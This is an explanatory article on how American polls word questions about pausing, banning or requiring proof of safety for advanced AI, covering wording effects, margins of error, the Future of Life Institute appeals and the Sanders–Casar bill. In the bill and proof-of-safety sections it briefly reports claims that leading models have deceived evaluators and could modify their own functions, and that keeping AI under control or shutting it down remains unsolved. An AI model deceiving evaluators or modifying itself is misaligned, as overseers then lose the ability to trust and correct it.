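# Public support for requiring proof that AI is safe compared with support for pausing AI

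## What the two kinds of question ask

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked the public about two ways to restrict the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). The first would forbid companies to build or release it until they have shown that it is safe. The second would pause its development for a time. Either rule could halt the same work, but public support for the two sometimes differs, and the answers depend a good deal on how pollsters ask the question.

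A proof-first question is about whether developers should have to show that AI is safe before they build or release it. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll from an American advocacy group, respondents said whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them". In a stricter version, developers would need proof before building the AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the results of a June 2026 poll by an American research group, likely voters said whether they agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control of them.

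In a pause question, pollsters ask whether AI development should stop for a time, using words such as "pause" or "moratorium". On 3 April 2023, for example, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".

A hybrid question combines a pause with a requirement to prove safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) included a policy labeled "Immediate pause until safety is proven". The AI Policy Institute offered voters a "Ban" that would make it illegal to build anything more powerful than today's systems "for the time being", until research had proved such systems safe. Hybrid and proof-first questions are similar, since a company that may not build until it demonstrates control is already under a ban that a demonstration would lift. But a proof-first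 question describes a duty that the company has to meet, while a hybrid question describes an order to stop that can be lifted.

### Two public appeals

The pause entered public debate with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023 its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. (Developers train a model by running it through very large amounts of data.) They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that the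 pause would not cover other AI research or products already on the market.

The letter also included the idea of proof. It said that powerful systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be ...", and that the protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Fortune (2023) reported both the six-month pause and the condition about confidence. YouGov's question a few days later mentioned only the pause, so respondents were not judging the condition.

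No pause followed. By September 2023 the letter had more than 30,000 signatories. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were caught in a "race to the bottom".

The second appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, appeared on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories asked for a prohibition on developing it, with no time limit, to be lifted only once there was wide agreement among scientists that developers will do the work "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Institute's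 count of signatories later passed 134,000. The Institute released a poll at the same time as the statement, summarised in its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the poll, 64% of adults backed an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

People described the 2025 statement in different ways. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, a news report for Fortune, used the words "ban", "halt" and "moratorium" for it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's description would suit a question about requiring proof of safety first,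 while Nolan's would suit a question about a pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* contrasted the statement with the 2023 letter, which asked for a specific policy on a clear time frame, and said the 2025 statement's strength lay in the breadth of the people behind it. Critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work.

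In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked likely voters an almost identical question, which appears in its *AI Principles* (2026). The question is a hybrid of the two kinds, and the main change in wording was from "buy-in" to "support".

A rule that nobody may build superhuman AI without proof of safety would hardly restrict developers who had the proof, but it would amount to a pause if nobody could produce it. Many supporters of regulation think nobody can at present. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports their argument that keeping AI under human control remains an unsolved problem, and adds that researchers have treated even reliable shutdown as an open problem since before the current systems existed. If they are right, the pause would have no end date and could easily outlast the six months that the 2023 signatories asked for.

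### The parts of a question

A pollster writing a question on either proposal has five things to decide, including the action word and the ending condition. The action word, such as "pause", "ban", "prohibit", "not build" or "require proof", describes what happens to the work. The ending condition is what would let the work go ahead, such as a date, a new law, proof of safety or agreement among scientists. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), for example, the pause lasts until stronger regulations are in place, with no requirement to prove safety.

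The pollster also has to choose which stage of AI work and which kind of AI to ask about. A company that needs proof only before release can keep building in the meantime, whereas a rule about development also covers work before release. YouGov's phrase "some kinds of AI development" leaves respondents mostly to guess which kinds are meant. In its 2025 poll, the Future of Life Institute separated superhuman AI from expert-level AI, meaning autonomous AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks.

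Answers can also depend on what respondents have read beforehand, including earlier questions. YouGov's 2023 question opened with the news that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter about "profound risks to society and humanity". The Future of Life Institute described expert-level and superhuman AI to its respondents and noted that proponents expect great benefits and critics warn of serious risks. In the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire, the item on smarter-than-human AI comes directly after a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful systems. Such effects can be large. In a December 2008 poll described in the Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 88% of Americans who had just been asked to rate President Bush were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

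Finally, the answer options vary. Some pollsters offer yes or no, some offer a scale from strong support to strong opposition, and some use a forced choice between stated alternatives, often with a "not sure" option.

| Poll | Action word | Ending condition | Stage and kind of AI | Answer options | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | pause | six months | development, "some kinds" | support or oppose | 69% |
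| Verasight, July–August 2025 | temporary pause | stronger regulations | development of AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | support or oppose | 67% |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | require proof | proof of safety | release of AI companies' systems | yes or no | 76% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | prohibit | scientific consensus and public support | development of superintelligence | agree or disagree | 69% |
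| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | not build | demonstrated control | building AI smarter than humans | agree or disagree | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | ban | research proving safety | building AI more powerful than today's | ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | ban | research proving safety | building AI more powerful than today's | ban or mandatory safeguards | 21% |

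The questions that say "not build" and "pause" also differ in their ending conditions, the AI they cover and their answer options, and the polls are three years apart, so the right-hand column doesn't show that "not build" is more popular than "pause". The two ban questions are the only ones that match in everything except the alternative offered.

### Reading the results

Pollsters isolate the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give two or more versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of one sample. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in answers too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

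Some of those differences are framing effects, which are changes in the answers caused by how a choice is described rather than by what the choice is. In a 2005 example from Pew, 51% favoured making it legal for doctors to give terminally ill patients "the means to end ...", but 44% favoured making it legal for doctors to help the same patients commit suicide. Other differences arise because one wording adds a new fact for respondents to weigh. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew that they favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question included the possibility of thousands of American casualties. Answers to questions on AI can change in the same way when a pollster mentions lost economic benefits or competition from China.

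Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with or support whatever a question proposes. Pew reports that it is stronger among people who know less about the subject, so it is worth watching for in polls on superhuman AI. YouGov tried to measure it in Britain with a split ballot on the war in Ukraine. Between 22% and 24% agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, but only 17% chose "too little" when "too much" and "about the right amount" were also options. The second version added a middle answer as well as no longer asking people to agree, so acquiescence may not account for the whole drop. Subtracting five to seven points from the 82% in the table would still leave a large majority. But an effect of that size could explain much of a modest gap between an agree-or-disagree question and one in another format.

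Hybrid questions can also be double-barrelled, meaning that they cover two proposals but allow only one answer. Someone who wants proof of safety but not an immediate pause has no good way to answer "Immediate pause until safety is proven". The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 question combined a prohibition with two separate conditions for lifting it, and 24% of voters answered "not sure".

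The margin of error is how far random sampling alone would usually move a result. According to the Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true figure. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a result of 65%, the margin is about 3 percentage points.

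The margin of error for the difference between two polls is wider than the margin for either poll alone, because chance affects both results. If two polls of 1,000 people each find support near 65%, the margin for the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35/1,000), or 4.2 points. A gap between 65% and 68% could therefore easily be due to chance, while a gap between 65% and 70% probably is not.

Weighting raises that threshold. Pollsters count some respondents as more than one person and others as less so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education, which makes the results more variable. Statisticians call this increase the design effect. In *MoE Machine*, an online calculator from the polling firm Langer Research, a design effect of 1.5 reduces 1,000 interviews to the equivalent of 667. The gap needed between the two polls then grows from 4.2 points to about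 5.1.

Not all published margins of error account for weighting. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points for 1,007 people, and the Future of Life Institute reports 4.7 for its 1,004 voters in February 2026. Simple random sampling would give 3.1 for samples of that size. For their 2025 polls of 2,000 adults, Demand Progress and the Future of Life Institute both report 2.2 points, which is the margin without any allowance for weighting. These margins are smaller partly because the samples are larger and partly because they leave out the effect of weighting.

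Many of these polls also use opt-in panels, whose members volunteered to take surveys. Strictly, a margin of error requires a random sample. In *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), the American pollsters' association AAPOR describes a different measure for opt-in polls, the credibility interval, and warns that it relies on assumptions that may be hard to validate. The margin printed on an opt-in poll is best treated as the minimum uncertainty.

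Between 7 and 11 April 2023, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings of the pause question. Support was 57% for the bare question, 61% for the original wording, which mentioned the technology leaders' letter, and 60% for a version that added the critics' reply. Each group had only about 333 people, so a difference of less than roughly 7 points could plausibly be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The original wording had drawn 69% support on 3 April, and sampling error would not usually produce an 8-point drop. By the later poll, the letter was no longer fresh news, and different questions came before the one on the pause.

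## How support changes with the words pause, ban, prevent and not allow

The verb in a question about restricting something can change the answers a great deal. In 1941 the researcher Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment in which some Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Although not allowing the speeches means the same as forbidding them, 75% of the first group would not allow them, while 54% of the second group would forbid them, according to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*. Survey researchers call this pattern the forbid/allow asymmetry.

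Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser confirmed the asymmetry in 1981. One question they asked was whether the government should forbid the showing of X-rated movies (quoted in Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues, 2018, *I Don’t Know. The Effect of Question Polarity on No-opinion Answers*). Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization*, report that a 2014 project repeated Rugg's question 36 times, in ten countries and seven languages, and found the same effect, although with convenience samples. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) pools the research since 1940 and reports an effect that is large on average but varies hugely in size. Rugg's gap of 21 points is therefore a poor guide to the gap on any other subject.

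### Why people will not allow what they would not forbid

Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that the word "forbid" makes the "implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". Four later experiments with 1,008 German adults, described in *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, supported the idea that indifferent people say no to both questions because they don't want to endorse either a prohibition or the activity itself. If that were the whole explanation, Rugg's results would mean that 54% of Americans were firmly against the speeches, 25% would allow them, and 21% were indifferent. The indifferent group would have counted as opponents of the speeches only when the question said "allow".

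Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, concluded that "forbid" and "allow" questions measure the same attitude, which people express differently on the answer scale. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, modelled both how people answered questions on medical and ethical issues and how long they took. They fitted the model to the "allow" questions and tested it on the "forbid" questions. The model worked when they assumed that people need to pass a higher threshold before they will answer "forbid". Someone who mildly dislikes an activity could then refuse to allow it and also refuse to forbid it, without any change of mind.

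On both accounts, the asymmetry should be larger on subjects where many people have weak opinions. Superhuman AI is probably such a subject, since most people have had little reason to form a firm view on it.

The verb may also affect how people respond to arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* tested this in three experiments with a total of 655 participants, on genetically modified organisms, euthanasia and barbecuing in public places. Participants read arguments for and against, and their attitudes changed more when the question was about forbidding than when it was about allowing. Pollsters often put arguments before questions on AI, and those arguments could affect answers to a "ban" question more than answers to an "allow" question.

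### What the asymmetry predicts for AI

Saying that AI "should not be developed until" it is safe withholds permission, as "not allow" does, while "ban" describes an act of prohibition, as "forbid" does. If the asymmetry between "forbid" and "not allow" applies here, more people would support "should not be developed until" than "ban until", even where the two rules would stop the same work. This is inferred from experiments on other subjects, and there are at least two reasons to expect a smaller gap than Rugg's.

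The AI questions differ in form from Rugg's. His respondents rejected the speeches by saying no to a question about allowing them, so an indifferent person who said no to everything was counted as an opponent. In the AI Policy Institute's question on AI smarter than humans, respondents supported the restriction by agreeing that companies "should not build" it, so an indifferent person who declined to endorse anything would not be counted as a supporter. Kamoen and colleagues also note that people tend to resist negative statements, whether these contain "not" or a word such as "forbid". A closer match to Rugg's question would be "Should companies be allowed to build superhuman AI before they have proved it safe?", with "no" as the restrictive answer.

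The effect of wording also depends on the subject of the question. If Rugg was right about civil liberties, "forbid" was an especially unattractive word for a question about speech. Silber and colleagues found a related pattern with a question about whether someone should be allowed to speak publicly against religion. In 1974, adding the words "the freedom" to the question had raised American support for allowing the speech from about 66% to 72%. In new surveys of 23,370 people, the effect appeared in the United States and four of ten other countries, all places where people particularly value freedom. A ban on building superhuman AI would restrict a handful of companies, and respondents may not see it as a threat to anyone's liberties.

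A split-ballot experiment could measure the gap directly. Half the sample would say whether the government should ban companies from building superhuman AI until they prove it safe, and the other half whether the government should allow companies to build it before they prove it safe. Both halves would need the same answer options. With 500 people in each half, a difference of more than about 6 points would be hard to attribute to chance, not accounting for weighting.

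### Slow, pause, prevent and ban in the 2023 polls

Most AI polls that change the verb also change several other parts of the question. The most useful comparisons are within a single sample, because they at least keep the respondents and the date the same.

One such sample comes from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a cautious approach to AI. Its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* describes its first poll, for which YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online between 18 and 21 July 2023. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the wording of many of the questions in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list it updated until January 2024. The list also includes an online survey of 2,052 people by the polling company Public First, dated 19 March 2023.

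The Sentience Institute also asked Americans about slowing, pausing and banning AI in one survey, a 2023 supplement to its nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey.

Two more AI Policy Institute polls from 2023 used the verbs "restrict" and "prevent". In December, 75% of 1,222 voters said that the government should restrict what private companies can do when training AI models, according to the institute's *Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*. In the other poll, conducted with YouGov, 63% of Americans said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI. The institute gave those results to Vox, and the figure here comes from a summary of the Vox story, *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI*.

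| Action word | Poll, 2023 | What respondents judged | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow down | AI Policy Institute, July | slowing "the development and deployment" of AI, or speeding it up | 72% |
| stop or slow | AI Policy Institute, July | whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% |
| pause | AI Policy Institute, July | "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% |
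| prevent | AI Policy Institute | regulation that actively prevents superintelligence | 63% |
| restrict | AI Policy Institute, December | government limits on what companies do when training models | 75% |
| ban | Public First, March | "Banning new research into AI" | 24% |
| slow | Sentience Institute | government regulation that slows AI development | 71% |
| pause | Sentience Institute | a six-month pause on AI development | 69% |
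| ban | Sentience Institute | a ban on developing general AI smarter than humans | 63% |

In the July poll, support fell from 72% to 62% to 49% as the proposals became stronger. The same people answered all three questions, so differences in sample or year can't explain the drop. Support was 62% when the question said "stopped or significantly slowed" and 49% when it said "a legally enforced pause", but opposition barely changed, from 26% to 25%. The share who took neither side grew from 12% to 26%. Among people who took a side, support was 70% for stopping or slowing and 66% for the pause, a much smaller difference.

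The verb alone probably didn't produce so many extra undecided voters. During the 2014 local elections in Utrecht, Kamoen and colleagues randomly gave visitors to a voting advice website positive or negative versions of 16 statements, such as whether the city should allow the most polluting cars in its centre or ban them. For pairs like this, about 4.6% had no opinion on the positive version and 4.1% on the negative one. The visitors were better educated and more interested in politics than average, so the effect might be larger in a normal sample, but it would have to be many times larger to match the AI result. The pause question also mentioned legal enforcement and was about "research" rather than "progress", and it may have offered a neutral answer that the other question lacked.

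The results on slowing AI are more consistent. The AI Policy Institute asked about it in a shorter and a more detailed version, and 72% preferred slower development in both. The institute's release reports that 8% wanted faster development, while the list from AI Impacts gives 12%. After brief arguments, 82% agreed with a still milder statement, that "we should go slowly and deliberately". Someone content with the present pace could also agree with that, so the extra 10 points don't necessarily reflect more demand for a slowdown.

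The word "ban" appears far less popular than the others, but the difference has as much to do with what would stop, and for how long, as with the word itself. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) summed up that year's polls by saying that most people supported a pause on some AI development "but not a ban on AI". The ban question it lists is from Public First, whose poll found that 24% thought a ban was a good idea and 48% a bad one. That ban would have covered all new AI research, including work on tools for doctors or translators, whereas YouGov's pause was for six months and covered only "some kinds" of development.

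The Sentience Institute's results support that reading. Its survey found 63% in favour of a ban on general AI smarter than humans, 39 points more than Public First found for a ban on new research. Public First also used different answer options ("good idea" or "bad idea"), and AI was in the news a great deal between March and the later survey, but these differences seem unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. More likely, people who would reject a ban on AI in general will accept one on a kind of AI that worries them. The Sentience Institute survey also found that 64% backed a global ban on data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans.

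Within that survey, support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI was only 6 points below support for a six-month pause and 8 points below support for regulation that slows AI. This is probably the best evidence from 2023 on how much the word "ban" lowers support for a proposal, but the ban and the pause differed in more than the verb. The ban had no stated end, which should have made it less popular, but it covered a narrower and more alarming kind of AI, which should have made it more popular. These differences may have partly cancelled out, so the effect of the verb could be larger or smaller than 6 points.

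The Sentience Institute's figures are also probably affected by acquiescence, with some respondents agreeing with whichever version of the question they saw. While 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, 37% said they opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. These shares add up to 108%, but they would total less than 100% if everyone answered consistently and some had no view. The reversed question would put support nearer to 63%, so reversing it had about as much effect as changing "slow" to "ban".

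Support also varies a lot between polls that use the same verb. In 2023, support for a pause ranged from 49% in the AI Policy Institute's July poll to 69% in the Sentience Institute's survey, with YouGov's August poll at 58%. YouGov and the Sentience Institute both asked about a six-month pause, so most of the 11-point gap between them must come from something other than the verb. The treatment of undecided people may explain it. In YouGov's poll, 19% opposed the pause and 23% took no side. If those who took no side were excluded, support would have been 75%.

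Support was 63% for both "prevent" and "ban" when the verbs applied to AI beyond human ability. "Restrict" reached 75%, but a company can train a model under restrictions, so people who chose it weren't necessarily asking for any work to stop.

### Not build, ban and oppose in 2026

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is weak evidence of the asymmetry Rugg found, although it contains a gap of similar size. Among the same voters, 82% agreed with the "not build" statement and 63% preferred the ban to no regulation, a difference of 19 points compared with Rugg's 21. But the two questions had different answer options, and the ban covered more systems, since AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans.

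The answer options are the stronger reason for doubt, since support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory safeguards. In its report on the poll, the AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". If the alternative matters that much, the answer format could easily have produced the 19-point gap even if the verb had no effect.

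Party differences are harder to dismiss. Democrats and Republicans supported "not build" at nearly the same rate, 84% and 83%. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. With about 350 voters in each party, that 17-point gap is well beyond what chance would usually produce. Support for the ban was 11 points lower than support for "not build" among Democrats and 27 points lower among Republicans. Perhaps Republicans dislike the word "ban", or government prohibitions in general. But 24% of them chose no regulation, compared with 11% of Democrats, so some may have found the alternative more attractive. A split-ballot experiment with enough voters from each party could separate these explanations.

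A more recent poll asked about building superhuman AI without mentioning a rule against it. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In the same poll, 61% thought that humans would keep little or no control over such AI. People can oppose what companies do without wanting the government to stop them, so one might have expected this wording to attract more people than a prohibition would.

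In February 2026, 69% of likely voters agreed with the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence, 11 points more than supported the other poll's proposal. The gap is too big to be sampling error alone, and a dislike of prohibitions would have produced the opposite result. The prohibition came with conditions for lifting it, which may have reassured people who would not want to rule out superhuman AI altogether. The institute also asked people whether they agreed with a restriction, so the tendency to agree with survey statements would have raised its figure. The two polls also sampled different groups of voters seven months apart.

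The 58% also doesn't show that opposition has weakened since 2025. Bryson Gillette also carried out the Future of Life Institute's survey from 29 September to 5 October 2025, in which 64% backed an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Using the same firm removes one source of variation, but the 2025 survey covered all adults, not just registered voters, and asked about a policy on advanced AI. To measure a trend, the firm would have to ask the same kind of sample the same question again.

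Strongly worded proposals can still get large majorities. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would temporarily halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules, and would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Because the question covered both measures, the 68% could include people who wanted the pause and accepted the prohibition only as part of the package, as well as people who cared mainly about the prohibition.

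## How support changes with what would end the pause

A proposed pause on AI can last until a fixed date, until new rules are in place, until somebody proves that the AI is safe, or indefinitely. Majorities have supported at least one proposal of each type. No pollster appears to have changed the ending while keeping the rest of the question the same, so the evidence on how much the ending matters comes from polls that also differ in other ways.

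### What people accept with each ending

A pause with a fixed end date can end without anyone judging whether AI has become safer. Companies could have resumed work after the six months in YouGov's 2023 question even if AI was no safer. People who support such a pause accept a short delay, which would become permanent only if the government kept extending it.

If a pause lasts until new rules are in place, lawmakers or regulators decide when it ends. They could end it within weeks by passing a weak law, or prolong it for years by failing to agree on any law. Supporters therefore have to trust them to act and to write decent rules.

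If a pause ends only when AI is proved safe, its length depends on what researchers can show and who judges their work. If nobody ever produced the proof, the pause would become permanent without anyone having chosen that. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban that would last until research had proved more powerful systems safe, but the question didn't say who would do the research or decide whether it was good enough. Voters seem to care about that, since 62% in the same poll wanted the federal government to set safety standards and check whether companies met them, while 24% preferred to let companies set the standards and check themselves.

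*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes OpenAI as saying that it would "halt further development", and Meta that it would "stop development", if their AI outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Under a pledge like this, the company decides when to stop and start again. Sanders' office complains that the companies have taken no meaningful steps to keep their promises.

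Supporting a ban with no end is the biggest commitment, although a later Congress could still repeal it. Under either this ban or a pause that lasts until Congress passes new rules, companies could resume only after Congress passed a law. That law would be the expected next step after the pause, but it would reverse the ban. Some people who back a permanent ban may not mean it to last forever. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

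### A pause until regulations are stronger

The clearest test of support for a pause that ends with new rules is Verasight's poll of 1,509 American adults, which ran from 30 July to 4 August 2025. Respondents read that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Of the respondents, 67% supported the proposal (36% strongly), 16% opposed it (5% strongly) and 17% were not sure.

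Verasight recruited its panel partly by contacting random addresses and texting random phone numbers, and partly through targeted online recruitment, so it probably depends less on people who seek out surveys than a purely opt-in panel does. With a reported margin of error of 3.1 points, a majority clearly agreed, but it is harder to say what they agreed to.

The question called the pause temporary, but the condition for ending it doesn't guarantee that. The question didn't say how much stronger the regulations had to be, or which government had to pass them. If "stronger regulations" meant a new federal law on AI, a pause that began in August 2025 would still have been in force at the end of October 2026, when Mousicos reported that there was no such law. That is about 15 months, more than twice as long as the pause in YouGov's question. But respondents could have had almost any new rule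 in mind, including one that companies would find easy to meet.

Some of the 67% may also have wanted regulation more than a pause, and the stronger regulations that would end the pause could have been what attracted them to the proposal. Verasight also asked how confident people were that regulators could enforce AI rules and keep pace with new technology. Its *How AI use is spreading while trust trails* describes that confidence as lower than support for safety testing. A person who supports a pause until there are stronger regulations may therefore doubt that the regulations will make it safe to resume.

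Support was almost the same as the 69% that YouGov found for a six-month pause in 2023. The comparison is weak because the polls were more than two years apart and YouGov asked about "some kinds" of AI development, while Verasight described AI that outperforms people. Concern about more powerful AI could have raised support in 2025 and hidden a dislike of the longer pause. Still, the result gives no sign that replacing a fixed end date with an open-ended condition greatly reduces support.

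### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It contains two restrictions, one temporary and one permanent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes Sanders' summary, in which he called for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence".

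The permanent ban would cover both building and deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part sets a lower bar than the usual definition, since AI could meet it by merely matching people. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a slightly higher bar in the bill's text, which covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

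The ban might also reach AI well short of superhuman. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said it would cover systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. The AI Policy Institute reports that supporters of regulation believe leading models have already deceived evaluators in controlled tests. Stan instead describes the ability to self-modify as a warning sign for the regulator to watch for. The difference matters a great deal to developers, but most people who hear "superintelligence" probably imagine something much more capable than today's systems.

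The pause would start immediately and apply to less powerful AI. Stan reports that it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computer calculations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

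When the pause ended, a system of permissions would replace the general halt, and the ban on superintelligence would stay in place. Companies would therefore have less freedom than they had before the pause. People who violated the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

The condition for ending the pause would also give the president a lot of power over how long it lasted. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and having the department write weak rules. The pause might also never begin. Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill faced "long odds" in a Congress that had struggled to agree on less sweeping rules for AI.

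### One answer to two proposals

Data for Progress published its poll on the bill a week after the announcement and two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the legislation, so voters were judging a short description of the proposal. Common Dreams reported that 68% were in favour and 25% against, but it paraphrased the question. In its paraphrase, the temporary pause and the permanent ban are a single proposal.

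By this account, the question was double-barrelled because it combined a pause and a ban. Among voters who wanted only one of them, some would probably say yes because they liked that part, and others would say no because they disliked the other.

Some people do hold mixed views like these. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as praising the sponsors for confronting the risks of superintelligence but preferring a "more measured approach" over the bill's ban. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Some of those critics might accept a worldwide ban on superintelligence and still reject the American pause.

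The table gives three invented electorates in which the poll would produce the same result. All the figures are percentages of voters.

| Electorate | Want both | Want only the pause | Want only the ban | Who answers "support" | Poll result | Support for the pause | Support for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 0 | 0 | people who want both | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| B | 38 | 20 | 10 | people who want either part | 68 | 58 | 48 |
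| C | 68 | 15 | 5 | people who want both | 68 | 83 | 73 |

In electorate B, fewer than half of voters want the permanent ban, but the poll finds 68% support for a proposal that includes it. In electorate C, the poll also finds 68% support for the proposal, but support for the pause is much higher. Readers can't determine from the poll result alone which electorate is closest to the real one.

The double-barrelled wording also makes the poll almost useless for comparing support for different endings. The pause would end when a regulator had set rules, while the ban would have no end, so the 68% can't count as support for either policy alone. Common Dreams' account doesn't make clear whether voters read what would end the pause or only that it was temporary.

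A pollster who wants to know whether the public supports the bill has to describe both parts, because members of Congress would vote on the whole bill. But to learn why people support it, the pollster would also need to ask about each part separately, preferably putting each question to a different randomly chosen group so that one answer didn't influence the next.

Other polls suggest that each part might win a majority by itself. A majority supported the pause that Verasight asked about, and most voters in Bryson Gillette's September 2026 poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But the two polls asked different people different questions.

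Common Dreams reports support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans. If each group made up about a third of the 1,300 voters, the 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would be somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, even with a reasonable allowance for weighting. But it is smaller than the 17-point gap in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, where respondents chose between a ban and no regulation.

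More Republicans backed this proposal than chose a ban that would last only until research proved AI safe, which is surprising if a permanent ban put many of them off. The June question may have lowered their support for that ban by offering "no regulation" as the alternative. The Data for Progress question may have raised their support for the proposal by including a milder measure, the pause. It would help to know whether that question named the bill's sponsors, since some Republicans might have answered differently if they knew that both were progressives.

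### Whether a condition reassures people

A condition for ending a pause gives people a reason for it and suggests that it will end. Someone who hopes AI will lead to new medicines may find it easier to support a pause until there are good rules than a permanent ban. The bill's sponsors seem to have expected worries about losing such benefits. Roll Call reports that Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

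There is little direct evidence on whether people prefer a restriction that ends. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, with no stated end. That is within the 57% to 69% range of support YouGov found the same year for a six-month pause. The two pollsters asked about different kinds of AI, which could hide a preference for a fixed end date. The comparison also doesn't show whether a condition for ending the restriction would reassure people.

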